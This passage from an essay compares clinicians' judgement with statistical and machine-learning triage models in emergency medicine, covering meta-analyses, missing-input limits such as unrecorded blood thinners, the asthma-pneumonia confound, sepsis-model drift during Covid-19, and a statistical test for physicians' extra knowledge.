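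In most of these studies, the clinicians had all the data the formula used and more, and the formula never had data that the clinicians lacked. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which clinicians did better, but the eight studies that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common. The clinicians' training and experience made little difference to the results.

Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, looked only at predictions by mental health practitioners. In their strictest sample of 48 predictions, statistical methods did better in 52%, clinicians did better in 10%, and the two performed about equally well in 38%. Neither meta-analysis focused on emergencies, and a method that is accurate on average can still miss a dangerous number of them.

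### Why a formula wins almost by definition

Recht argues that the formula's success follows almost automatically from the way Meehl set up the question. His argument has four steps:

1. Put all the patients with exactly the same inputs into one group. Under Meehl's rules, everyone in the group must get the same prediction, *p*, because the inputs give no grounds for treating them differently.
2. Agree in advance on a penalty, *S*(*p*, *y*), for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*. Here *y* is 1 if the patient has the outcome and 0 if not.
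3. Work out the group's average penalty. If a share *q* of the group has the outcome, the average is *q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0). The penalty for the whole population is the average of the group penalties, weighted by group size.
4. Choose the *p* that makes each group's penalty as small as possible. Apart from the penalty itself, this choice depends only on *q*, the frequency of the outcome in the group.

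Anyone who knows the frequencies can therefore calculate the best predictions, and a clinician with the same inputs can at most equal them.

Suppose a hospital records only whether a bleeding patient's haemoglobin is normal or low. Of 100 patients with normal haemoglobin, 5 will need treatment, and of 100 patients with low haemoglobin, 70 will. The rule that makes the most correct predictions is to predict "no treatment" for everyone with normal haemoglobin and "treatment" for everyone with low haemoglobin. It is correct for 95 + 70 = 165 of the 200 patients, or 82.5%.

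Suppose a clinician knows both frequencies exactly and tries to pick out the individuals who will need treatment. She names 5 patients with normal haemoglobin and 70 with low haemoglobin. If her choices within each group are no better than chance, she will correctly classify an average of 90.5 patients in the first group and 58 in the second. That is 74% overall, which is lower than if she had predicted the more common outcome for everyone in each group.

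The best prediction also depends on how each kind of error is penalised. If a missed patient counts as 99 times as bad as a needless admission, sending home everyone with normal haemoglobin gives 5 × 99 = 495 penalty points, while admitting them gives 95. The best rule is then to admit all 200 patients, although only 75 need treatment. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that once people agree how to score decisions, the scoring method determines which decision is best.

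### What the argument assumes

Recht's derivation compares the clinician with the best rule in hindsight, which nobody has when the patient arrives. Real rules use frequencies from earlier patients, which are a good guide only if future patients resemble them. Recht warns that medical risk assessments may stay unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years.

Estimating the frequencies also requires data from many patients. Twenty yes-or-no inputs define more than a million possible groups, and most will be empty even in a large hospital's records. Model builders have to fill the gaps by assuming how the inputs combine, and those assumptions may be wrong.

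Everyone must also agree beforehand on which outcome to predict. If that outcome is transfusion, a physician who admits a patient because the patient would be alone overnight gets no credit for preventing a fall.

The argument requires that patients with the same inputs get the same prediction, so it doesn't apply when a clinician uses outside information. Suppose the clinician in the example noticed something that identified four of the five patients who needed treatment despite normal haemoglobin. She would be right about 99 of the 100 patients with normal haemoglobin, while the best rule based on haemoglobin would be right about 95. Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such things, as in his broken-leg case, but he wanted to check how often they were right when they believed they had.

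Some psychologists rejected using group statistics to predict what an individual will do. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending, because the causes in his own life determine what he will do. But the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill argued in 1952 that if every patient really were unique, clinicians would have no basis for choosing a treatment from what had happened to earlier patients. Hill's argument seems stronger for triage, since clinicians who trust their experience are also relying on past cases.

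### Inconsistent judgement

The derivation cannot fully explain the early results, because some of the successful formulas were far from optimal. Burgess gave all his facts equal weight, and Wittman chose the weights by judgement. But both formulas always gave the same prediction for the same inputs, whereas a clinician may judge two identical patients differently, perhaps because one arrived at the end of a night shift.

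The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts given as probabilities, makes it possible to calculate the cost of inconsistency. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. In a group with frequency *q*, a forecast of *p* has an average penalty of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

A forecaster who has only the group's inputs cannot avoid the first term on the right. The second term is zero only if the forecast equals the frequency. Suppose a clinician forecasts a 50% risk for half of the patients with low haemoglobin and 90% for the rest, for no good reason. Her forecasts average 70%, which is correct for the group, but each one is 20 points off. This adds 0.04 to the unavoidable penalty of 0.21.

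Yes-or-no decisions have a similar problem. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015) point out in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* that clinicians' thresholds for diagnosing a disease are implicit and vary both between clinicians and within the same clinician.

### Triage nurses and a model in New York

*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested nurses against a model at six emergency departments of the Mount Sinai Health System. Over two months and 46,912 visits, nurses recorded at the end of triage whether they expected the hospital to admit the patient. The researchers had trained the model on about 1.8 million earlier visits, using vital signs, medical history, the nurse's severity rating and the text of the triage note.

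| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 81.6% | 64.8% | 85.7% |
| Model, predicting admission at a probability of 30% | 85.4% | 70.8% | 88.9% |
| Model, predicting admission at a probability of 10% | 64.7% | 94.3% | 57.6% |
| Predicting that every patient will go home | 80.6% | 0% | 100% |

The last row shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure here. The hospitals admitted only 9,123 of the patients, so predicting that everyone would go home would have been nearly as accurate as the nurses' predictions. At the 30% setting, the model identified about 540 more of the admitted patients than the nurses did and raised about 1,200 fewer false alarms, which is better evidence for it. The nurses could not have achieved both improvements just by changing how cautious they were.

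Some of the gap may come from inconsistency, since each of the 574 nurses may have had a different threshold. Mixing settings would make even the model less accurate. If staff used the 10% setting for a random half of the patients and the 50% setting for the rest, sensitivity would be about 70%, much the same as with the 30% setting for everyone. But specificity would fall from 89% to 77%, and accuracy to about 76%, which is lower than the nurses' accuracy.

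Adding the nurses' predictions to the model did not improve its accuracy. With a threshold of 50%, the model was 86.7% accurate alone and 86.2% accurate when the nurse's prediction was added as a vote. The vote was crude because a hesitant "yes" from a nurse counted as much as a confident one. The model also included much of what the nurses had noticed, through their notes and the severity level, which was one of its strongest predictors. As with Wittman's scale, the formula combined observations that in many cases came from clinicians.

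The study is less informative about ruling out emergencies. Nover and colleagues wanted to help hospitals plan beds, so the model predicts whether physicians will admit a patient, regardless of whether the patient needs to be in hospital. Even at the 10% setting, it missed 516 admitted patients, or 5.7%.

### Testing for heart attack

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer studied how emergency physicians decide whom to test for a heart attack. They built a model of each patient's risk, found the cases in which physicians' decisions departed from it, and looked for errors by checking what later happened to those patients.

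Physicians tested many patients whose predicted risk was low and who gained nothing from the test. They also left some patients with a high predicted risk untested, and those patients went on to have serious problems, including deaths. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they compared shifts with more testing to shifts with less.

Fear of lawsuits or payment for each test might explain why physicians tested too many people, but these incentives cannot easily explain why they also tested too few of the patients at high risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that physicians use too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to salient symptoms such as chest pain. Their study is stronger evidence against clinical judgement than the nurses' results, because it concerns harm to patients and the errors ran in both directions.

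### What an AUC does not show

Many studies of triage models report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots a model's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The AUC measures how often the model ranks an affected patient above an unaffected one, and Stanley and colleagues used it to compare bleeding scores.

In their 2026 meta-analysis, Ashour and El-Banna pooled four studies of models that predict critical care or deterioration in adult emergency patients and found an AUC of 0.874. Results varied between studies, and the AUC in a new setting could plausibly be between 0.803 and 0.922. In the four studies that allowed a direct comparison with another method, the AI-assisted model's AUC was higher by 0.065 to 0.120.

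Two imaginary models show why a high AUC does not establish that a model can rule out emergencies safely. Both have an AUC of 0.88:

- Model A ranks 88 of every 100 affected patients above all the unaffected patients, but ranks the other 12 below them. To catch 99 of the 100, staff would have to set the cut-off so low that it flagged every unaffected patient too.
- Model B ranks 76 of every 100 unaffected patients below all the affected patients, and scatters the other 24 randomly among them. Staff could send those 76 home without missing anyone.

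The AUC gives equal weight to every pair of affected and unaffected patients. But whether a score can safely rule out an emergency depends on the affected patients with the lowest scores, and a study may include few of them.

The AUC also does not measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about 5 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 5% will have the outcome. Halving all of that model's predicted risks would not change its AUC, but a hospital that sent home everyone below 1% would then discharge some patients with a risk of nearly 2%. Ashour and El-Banna found that poor reporting of calibration was one of the main weaknesses of the studies they reviewed.

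They also modelled the effect of AI-assisted triage and estimated that, per 10,000 visits, it might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses but 45 to 120 more false alarms. These figures depend on assumptions about prevalence and thresholds, and nobody has observed them in practice.

### Decision aids against emergency physicians

Clinicians do much better in direct comparisons in emergency medicine. David Schriger and two colleagues reviewed research on decision aids, including some individual tests, published in *Annals of Emergency Medicine* from 1998 to 2015. Morgenstern (2023) reports in *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine* that only 15 of 131 studies (11%) compared the aid with physicians' judgement. When the two were compared, judgement was better in 29% of cases and equivalent or mixed in 46%, which leaves about a quarter in which the aid was better. ACEP Now's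 *Published Clinical Decision Aids May Lack Validation* gives different totals, 171 articles and 21 publications with a direct comparison, but its count includes comparisons from other journals.

Sanders and colleagues reviewed 31 studies that tested diagnostic rules and clinical judgement on the same patients. They measured how many patients each method cleared and how many of those patients had the disease. In 36 of 46 comparisons (78%), the share of cleared patients who had the disease was similar for both methods. The rule's share was lower in two comparisons and higher in eight. No rule both missed fewer cases and cleared more patients than clinical judgement in any comparison.

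The table gives five of their examples.

| Condition and number of patients | Method | Sensitivity | Share of patients cleared | Share of cleared patients who had the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle or midfoot fracture, 647 | Judgement | 98% | 62% | 0.3% |
| | Ottawa rules | 98% | 24% | 0.6% |
| Acute coronary syndrome, 1,114 | Judgement | 96% | 26% | 0.7% |
| | ACI-TIPI formula | 100% | 5% | 0% |
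| Head injury in children, 1,065 | Judgement | 95% | 81% | 0.5% |
| | CHALICE criteria | 89% | 54% | 1.4% |
| Blood clot in the lung, 8,138 | Judgement | 71% | 67% | 3.0% |
| | PERC rule | 96% | 24% | 1.3% |
| Bacteria in the blood, 257 | Judgement | 53% | 79% | 8.5% |
| | Leibovici rule | 97% | 52% | 0.8% |

Acute coronary syndrome means a heart attack or a closely related emergency, so this comparison is the closest to the chest-pain pathways. Both methods cleared patients whose estimated risk was 2% or less. Physicians cleared about 290 people and missed two cases, while the formula cleared about 56 and missed none. This suggests that the physicians ruled out the condition quite safely and far more usefully than the formula did. But only 51 patients had the condition, so the true risk among those the physicians cleared could be as high as 2.5%.

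By contrast, clinicians missed about 17 of the 36 patients with blood infection, while the rule missed one but cleared far fewer people.

Sanders and colleagues attribute most differences of this kind to thresholds, and a study of 607 patients with a suspected clot in the lung supports them. Clinicians had a sensitivity of 54% and a specificity of 76%. The Wells score, a points total for such clots, had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 57% at a strict cut-off. At a looser cut-off, its sensitivity was 59% and its specificity was 78%, almost the same as the clinicians', so the difference at the strict cut-off came mostly from a more cautious threshold.

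The Wells score also relies partly on judgement, because it gives points if the clinician thinks a clot in the lung is the most likely diagnosis.

Several of the comparisons may overstate how well clinicians perform. In many of the studies, clinicians filled in a structured form before giving their opinion, which may have made them more careful than usual. In the ankle study, clinicians probably knew that every patient would have an X-ray, so they may have been more willing to say that a patient didn't need one. In the head-injury study, researchers identified injuries from records of scans, observation and readmission, so they could have missed an injury in a child whom clinicians had sent home without a scan. Other flaws favour the rules, since researchers often applied a rule afterwards and may have known the patient's diagnosis. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have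 a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects.

A more recent review, *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), compared prognoses by models and clinicians and again found little difference. The median AUC was 0.73 for models and 0.71 for clinicians. Of 124 comparisons, 25% favoured models, 28% favoured clinicians, and the rest showed no significant difference. Models were better calibrated in the four studies that compared calibration. A clinician may therefore rank patients as well as a model does but be less reliable at judging whether a particular patient's risk is 1% or 5%, which matters when discharge depends on a risk threshold. Most of the studies in the review had a high risk of bias.

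### Short decision trees for chest pain

A short formula can be useful. In *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?* (1997), Lee Green and David Mehr described a decision tree with three questions for choosing which patients with suspected heart disease should go to a coronary care unit. A patient with a particular change on the electrocardiogram goes straight to the unit. Without that change, a patient whose main complaint is not chest pain goes to an ordinary bed. A patient whose main complaint is chest pain goes to the unit if at least one of a few other risk factors is present.

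On a small sample of patients, the tree did about as well as a much longer formula that required a table of probabilities. Sanders and colleagues also note research in which simple rules of thumb were sometimes more accurate than statistical models. One likely reason is that a formula with many weights can fit accidental patterns in the patients used to build it. The tree is still an algorithm that gives every patient with the same three answers the same result, so its success is evidence against complexity but only indirect evidence for unaided judgement.

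### What separates the cases

Extra information cannot fully explain emergency physicians' better results. Clinicians also had extra information in most of the studies in Grove's meta-analysis, and it rarely helped them.

Different scoring methods explain some of the difference. The older studies mostly counted correct predictions, while the emergency studies counted how many affected patients each method cleared. Cautious physicians can do well on that second measure, even if they are poor at ranking patients by risk, by clearing only the patients who are most obviously unaffected and investigating everyone else.

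The quality of the formula matters too. Recht's argument guarantees success only for a rule that comes close to the true frequencies. Nover and colleagues fitted their model to about 1.8 million visits at the hospitals where they tested it, and included the nurses' notes as input. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score was developed from far fewer patients and uses only a few items about each. A short score may leave out much of what an examining physician can see, and applying it consistently cannot make up for the missing information.

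Formulas seem to do best when the relevant facts are already in the record and the hard part is weighing them, as with a long medical history. Clinicians are more likely to do as well as formulas when an examination answers the question, as it often does with an injured ankle. This explanation fits most of the results above, but it is an inference from studies that differ in many other ways.

Formulas therefore have no general advantage in ruling out emergencies. The proposed division of labour needs evidence, for each condition, that a formula does better than clinicians at a cut-off hospitals would actually use. Grove and Meehl also doubted that the two methods simply complement each other. They argued that someone still has to combine the facts about a patient into one prediction, and that using both methods doesn't settle how to do it.

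Meehl proposed recording how often clinicians are right when they say they are surer than usual about a patient. Nover and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Cameron and colleagues that did something close to this. Triage nurses predicted admission less accurately than a simple score overall, but more accurately than the score when they were confident that a patient would be admitted.

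## What a model cannot take into account

Triage nurses who feel sure that a patient needs admission may do better than a score because they have noticed something the score leaves out. A formula cannot respond to a fact that its inputs do not reflect, even if it is more accurate on average than any clinician. The proof takes only a few lines. It does not follow that machines cannot reason flexibly at all, a much larger claim that people sometimes confuse with this one.

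### The argument from specification

1. A fitted model is a function. It turns a patient's recorded inputs into an output, such as a risk of 6%.
2. Two patients with the same inputs therefore get the same output.
3. Suppose the two patients differ in a fact that is not among the inputs, and that this fact gives one of them a higher risk.
4. One output cannot match two different risks, so it is wrong for at least one of the patients.

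In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) call patients "observationally indistinguishable" if a model's inputs are identical for them. A physician who can reliably tell such patients apart must be using information that the model lacks, and a statistical test can detect this.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 bleeding patients with identical inputs, 100 take a blood thinner, a drug that makes bleeding harder to stop, but the inputs don't include this. Of those 100, 15% will need urgent treatment, compared with 5% of the other 900. That makes 60 patients in all, so the best formula gives everyone a risk of 6%. This figure is perfectly calibrated for the group, but it is too low for the patients who take the drug and slightly too high for the rest. A hospital that discharges anyone with a risk below 10% would send all 1,000 home. A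 physician who asked about the drug would keep the 100 who take it, including the 15 who need treatment.

The usual measures of accuracy hardly register an omission like this. If a share *r* of the group has the missing fact, and the risk is *a* with it and *b* without it, then knowing who has it lowers the average Brier penalty by

*r*(1 − *r*)(*a* − *b*)².

In the example, that is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.0009, which takes the penalty from 0.0564 to 0.0555.

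Patients can also have the same score but different inputs. A patient who has fainted and a patient with liver disease, with no other findings, both score 2 on the Glasgow-Blatchford Score. A different formula could use the same inputs and give them different scores. Alur and colleagues therefore define indistinguishable patients relative to a class of models that a hospital could feasibly use. A physician may improve on every model in the class because she has outside information, or because she combines the inputs in a way that none of those models can. A more flexible model could remove only the second advantage.

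This limit comes from having a fixed set of inputs, so it can apply to people as well as machines. A specialist who hears only the score's nine inputs over the telephone has the same limit, while software that could ask the patient another question would have more information. The physician at the bedside will not necessarily do better, since she may forget to ask about the drug or give the answer too much weight.

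### A fact missing from the form

According to *Comparative performance of pre- and post-endoscopic risk scores for outcome prediction*, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score remains the most widely used score for finding low-risk patients. Alur and colleagues point out that it has no item for blood thinners and that the hospital's record may not list them either, for instance if the patient has had little contact with doctors. An emergency physician can ask about these drugs, but a language model could find them in the triage note only if somebody had written them there.

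It is less clear how much this gap matters. Scibelli, Mangano and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Upper Gastrointestinal Bleed Outcomes During Hospital Admission*, studied 13,440 adults admitted to 15 hospitals in the south-eastern United States with upper gastrointestinal bleeding. Of these, 939 took an oral blood thinner. Shock was about twice as common among patients on the newer blood thinners as among patients on none (4.3% against 2.0%), but they were also older and had more heart and kidney disease. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers found no significant increase in shock or deaths. Patients on apixaban or warfarin were less likely to die than those on no blood thinner.

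More than 60% of the patients on blood thinners also took a drug that suppresses stomach acid, compared with 39% of the others. Scibelli and colleagues speculate that the acid-suppressing drugs protected them. Admission decisions may also have affected the comparison. If physicians admit people on blood thinners even for minor bleeds, many of those admitted were never in much danger. The study did not compare patients with the same bleeding score, so it cannot show whether blood thinners increase the risk for someone who scores 0 or 1.

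*Comparative Evaluation of A4C, CHAMPS, and CAGIB Scores for Risk Stratification* reports that among dialysis patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, 28.6% of those on blood thinners died within 30 days, compared with 14.0% of the rest. Their average Glasgow-Blatchford Score was also higher, at 14.6 against 11.4, although the score does not count blood thinners. People who take them may be sicker, or bleed more, in ways that affect their blood tests and pulse, which the score does count. A model can therefore partly reflect a missing fact through its other inputs, and the omission causes errors only to the extent that those inputs fail to reflect it.

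### The broken leg

In Paul Meehl's best-known example, as Recht retells it, a statistical table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday. This Friday he has a broken leg, so anyone who knows this will put the chance near zero. Meehl returned to the example in a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, and explained that the formula has no term for broken legs because nobody in the 750 cases available to its imaginary builder had one.

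A score for gastrointestinal bleeding can also leave out a fact that should override it. Suppose a man has passed one black stool, but his pulse, blood pressure and blood tests are normal. He scores 1, and the American guideline suggests sending patients with a score that low home. But nine years ago, a surgeon repaired the main artery in his abdomen with a fabric graft. Such a graft can wear through into the bowel, and the first bleed is often small and followed hours or days later by a fatal one. A physician who learns of the graft will want an urgent scan and a surgeon despite the low score.

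The physician can infer the danger from the graft even if she has never met such a patient, because she knows where the artery lies and what would happen if it opened into the bowel. Anyone can similarly work out that a person who has just broken a leg is unlikely to go to the cinema that evening. A model fitted only to frequencies has no equivalent way to infer the danger.

A comparison of average accuracy would almost never detect the problem. If 1 patient in 10,000 has such a graft, and it raises the risk from 5% to 95%, knowing about it reduces the average Brier penalty by about 0.00008. Meehl's opponents could therefore be right about the individual patient even if every study found the model more accurate on average.

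The broken-leg example is unusually favourable to the clinician, because everyone can agree that the leg is broken and knows what follows. Much of what clinicians add to a score is less certain, such as an impression that a patient looks unwell. If clinicians overrode the formula on every such impression, they would lose its advantage.

### When treatment hides the danger

A model can have the relevant fact among its inputs and still give dangerous advice about it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the standard example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on data from about 14,000 patients with pneumonia to predict who would die, hoping to help doctors decide which patients to admit and which to treat at home. One of the models produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

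Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually admitted these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of the others. A hospital that used this pattern for triage would have sent home patients who needed that care to survive.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of asthmatic patients would die if treated at home, while 5% die after intensive care. Of comparable patients without asthma, 8% die after ordinary care. The records contain the 5% and the 8% but not the 20%, because hardly anyone with asthma was treated at home. A model fitted to these records correctly predicts who will die if doctors carry on as before, but triage requires predicting what will happen to a patient if the doctor sends her home.

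More data of the same kind would not help, because asthmatic patients would still die less often in a million further records. The researchers found the mistake because someone who knew some medicine could read the rule. A neural network trained on the same data ranked patients better than logistic regression, a simpler and more readable formula, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77. The team still chose logistic regression. They could correct the known asthma problem, but they worried that the network had learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

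Similarly, if doctors treat bleeding patients who take blood thinners more cautiously from the start, the records will understate how dangerous it would be to send those patients home.

### When the patients change

A model can also fail because the world has changed since it was built. Epic sells a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in the three weeks before and after the first Covid-19 cases. Alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because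 of spurious alerts.

Fever and fast breathing, which the model used as inputs, had often pointed to a bacterial infection, but during the pandemic they were often signs of Covid-19. The number of alerts cannot show how much less accurate the model became, because hospitals had postponed routine operations, which left them with sicker patients on average, and severe Covid-19 can itself cause sepsis.

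Recht notes that if new patients' outcomes are completely unlike past experience, neither the clinician nor the formula can predict them reliably. Clinicians in March 2020 had never treated Covid-19, but they knew a new disease had arrived, so they had reason to distrust old patterns before local data showed a change. Meehl's rules allow the statistician to use the same information, but someone still has to decide how it should affect the formula's weights.

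Most changes are less abrupt, and they reduce a model's accuracy gradually. Technology companies call this "staleness" and constantly retrain their prediction systems to limit it. A hospital can retrain its model too, but it first has to wait for the outcomes of new patients.

### Outcomes and choices outside the model

A model may leave out some risks because it was built to predict something else. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score was built only to make predictions about bleeding. Mohammadyari and colleagues describe it as weak at identifying patients who need a monitored bed, because it overlooks problems such as alcohol withdrawal, difficulty breathing and pneumonia from inhaled stomach contents. A heavy drinker with a score of 1 may have stopped bleeding for good and still have a seizure the next day, even though the score's prediction about the bleeding was correct.

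The model may also leave out the patient's aims. A woman with advanced cancer might score 9, which correctly indicates that a hospital would probably transfuse her, but she may prefer to spend the week at home. Recht observes that doctors and others with discretion often consider benefits that a statistical evaluation doesn't count, and that the person concerned cares more about the effect on them than about the average effect.

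A model can leave out options as well as aims. If the hospital can offer an endoscopy the next morning, a physician might send a borderline patient home with an appointment and a number to call. A rule with only two outputs, admit and discharge, does not include that plan. Its builders could add a third output, but only after someone had thought of the option and checked that the clinic had a place.

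### Adding the missing fact

Adding whatever the model leaves out works well for common facts. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score omits age, for example, but a newer score called CANUKA includes it, along with cancer. Mohammadyari and colleagues report that CANUKA's study population was 10,639 patients, which is plenty for estimating the effect of old age.

A new input can still get a strange weight. The Hirosaki score is a Japanese tool for predicting which patients need endoscopy. It treats taking antiplatelet drugs, which make blood less likely to clot, as a sign that a patient is *less* likely to need the procedure. The score was studied in only 212 patients, so this result might be due to chance. It might also be another asthma effect, if doctors had already given those patients something to protect the stomach.

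Each added input also splits the data into smaller groups. When Alur and colleagues grouped 2,893 bleeding patients who shared the same values for all nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, they got 669 groups, most containing only a handful of people.

Rare facts are much harder to add to a model. A fact present in 1 of 10,000 patients will appear about five times in 50,000 records. If three of those five patients had the outcome, the true risk for people with the fact could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Estimating it to within 10 percentage points would take roughly 96 patients with the fact, or nearly a million records. Kaiser's audit of triage covered over five million visits, so a health system of that size could make this estimate for one fact if staff had recorded it. But only a small share of those visits were for bleeding.

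There are also many rare facts. If each of 1,000 facts occurs independently in 1 of 10,000 patients, about one patient in ten has at least one of them. A model builder who tested all 1,000 at the usual 5% significance level would find about 50 significant even if none of them mattered.

The builder can avoid the counting problem by writing a rule from medical knowledge, such as "call a surgeon if the patient has an aortic graft", which doesn't need five cases to justify it. But someone has to think of each rule beforehand, and a list covering every such danger might take longer to work through than the examination it was meant to replace.

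*In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction* (Dana and Thomas, 2006) argues that clinicians supply information that frequency tables cannot capture, but that a mechanical rule should still determine the final decision. In one of its experiments, people's overall predictions were less accurate than a mechanical combination of smaller judgements.

A triage form could apply this idea with a single box for "I know of something that puts this patient at higher risk than the score suggests". If clinicians ticked it for one patient in ten, 50,000 records would contain 5,000 ticks, enough to estimate a weight for the box. This would turn many rare facts into one common input, but the weight would be an average of everything that led to a tick, from an aortic graft to a vague unease. The formula would add the same number of points for each, so someone would still need to act on the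 graft itself.

### Letting the model abstain

A model could abstain on unfamiliar patients and pass them to a clinician, which researchers call deferral. This is useful when the inputs show that something is unfamiliar. Software can easily flag a haemoglobin value entered in the wrong units, or a 15-year-old in a system built for adults.

Allowing the system to abstain would not help the man with the graft. He has a normal pulse, normal blood tests and one black stool, a combination that a bleeding score's developers will have seen many times. A rule for abstaining is also a function of the inputs, so if two patients have the same inputs, the system must abstain on both or on neither.

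A system that abstained whenever it had few exact precedents would have to hand over a large share of its cases, because most of the 669 groups of identical bleeding patients were tiny. Developers can loosen the rule by counting similar patients as precedents, but then they have to decide which differences matter, and they cannot take missing facts into account.

The pandemic is an intermediate case. The sepsis model's inputs for a single feverish patient in March 2020 may have been ordinary, so a check on individual inputs could easily have missed the change. The rise in alerts across a whole hospital was clear within weeks. Monitoring totals can show that a population has changed, but not which of today's patients the model has got wrong.

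### What clinicians overlook

Clinicians also work with a limited picture of the patient. They can give too much weight to the first information they receive (anchoring) or stop looking for other explanations once one seems to fit (premature closure). For example, a physician who decides that a heavy drinker is bleeding from swollen veins in the oesophagus may never ask whether he has had surgery on his aorta.

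In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (2023), Dan Ly, Paul Shekelle and Zirui Song looked for anchoring in the records of about 108,000 patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath at the emergency departments of American veterans' hospitals. Such patients may have a blood clot in the lung, which heart failure can mask. Physicians were 4.6 percentage points less likely to test for a clot if the reason for the visit, written at triage before they met the patient, mentioned heart failure. When they did test, they did so about 15 minutes later.

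Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure may have differed in other ways, so anchoring is not the only explanation. But the two groups were about equally likely to have a clot diagnosed within 30 days, which suggests that the physicians had not simply recognised patients at lower risk. Information from outside the model, such as the triage note, is supposed to give people an advantage, but here it seems to have led physicians to consider fewer diagnoses.

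Nurses in the Kaiser audit failed in a similar way, more often underestimating the urgency of patients on insulin. The broken-leg argument requires only that a clinician *can* take account of the unexpected fact, and people sometimes do so even when a tool recommends otherwise. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff who screened reports of child maltreatment were less likely to follow their tool when it displayed an incorrect risk score.

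Unlike a model's omissions, one physician's oversight may be caught by the next. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score omits blood thinners for every patient. A tired physician may forget to ask about them at 4 a.m., but the colleague who takes over at 7 may remember. This protection is weaker if the colleague starts by reading the first physician's diagnosis.

### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a broader case against machines in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls the kind of calculation that computers do well "reckoning". He uses "judgement" to mean deliberating with a commitment to the world itself, not just to a description of it, and taking responsibility for getting it right. Before anyone can calculate, someone has to divide the world into objects and properties, which Smith calls "registration". A person with judgement can recognise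 that a registration no longer fits and give it up. Smith argued that neither the machine learning of his day nor its proposed successors would achieve judgement in this sense.

Iron tablets, which can turn stool black, illustrate Smith's point. If a nurse ticks "black stool" for a patient who takes them, the bleeding score rises by a point. The tick accurately describes the stool, but the item is on the form because black stool usually contains digested blood. A nurse with judgement in Smith's sense remembers why the item is there and asks about iron tablets. Developers could add the tablets as another input, but Smith would reply that someone first had to realise that the old category had failed.

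Alan Turing answered a simpler argument of this kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The argument was that no set of rules could tell a person what to do in every situation, so people cannot be machines. Turing replied that people may lack a complete rulebook and still behave according to laws of nature that nobody has fully discovered. The lack of a rulebook therefore doesn't prove that a machine could never behave as flexibly as a person.

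A critic could make a similar objection to Smith. If software checked whether the patient took iron tablets and discounted the black stool, it would have done what the nurse did, whether or not it cared about the patient. Smith's best answer is probably that one such success proves little, because someone may have programmed that check. The nurse's concern for the patient gives her a reason to question categories that nobody warned her about.

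That answer defines judgement by how someone behaves across many unforeseen cases, which researchers can at least partly observe. It also makes Smith's position harder to use as an argument for human triage in every case. His distinction explains why a nurse might ask about the tablets, but a hospital would still have to find out how often its nurses ask about them.

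## Testing whether physicians know something the score does not

Hospitals rarely record everything their staff asked about or noticed, but if physicians noticed something useful, it should have affected their decisions. In 2023, Alur and colleagues published ExpertTest, a statistical test for this effect. They applied it to the 3,617 bleeding patients for whom they had compared physicians' decisions with cut-offs on the Glasgow-Blatchford Score.

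### Why accuracy cannot answer the question

Physicians made the right decision for 55% of those patients, and several cut-offs did better. It would be easy to conclude that the physicians had nothing to add, but Alur and colleagues use an invented example to explain why this doesn't follow. In the example, an outcome *Y* is the sum of three things:

*Y* = *X* + *U* + noise.

*X*, a fact in the record, can take any value from −2 to 2. *U*, a fact only the expert can see, ranges from −1 to 1. The noise is random variation that nobody can predict. An algorithm that has only *X* does best by predicting that *Y* will equal *X*. The expert sees both facts but counts each only as +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative. She is also inconsistent, which adds random error to her forecasts.

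The algorithm's average squared error is 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67. Rescaling her forecasts to correct for being generally too high, too low or too extreme reduces her error to 1.92 at best. Yet her forecasts contain information about *U* that the algorithm cannot get from *X*. If we remove the part of her forecast that comes from *X* and add a quarter of what remains to the algorithm's prediction, the error falls to 1.21.

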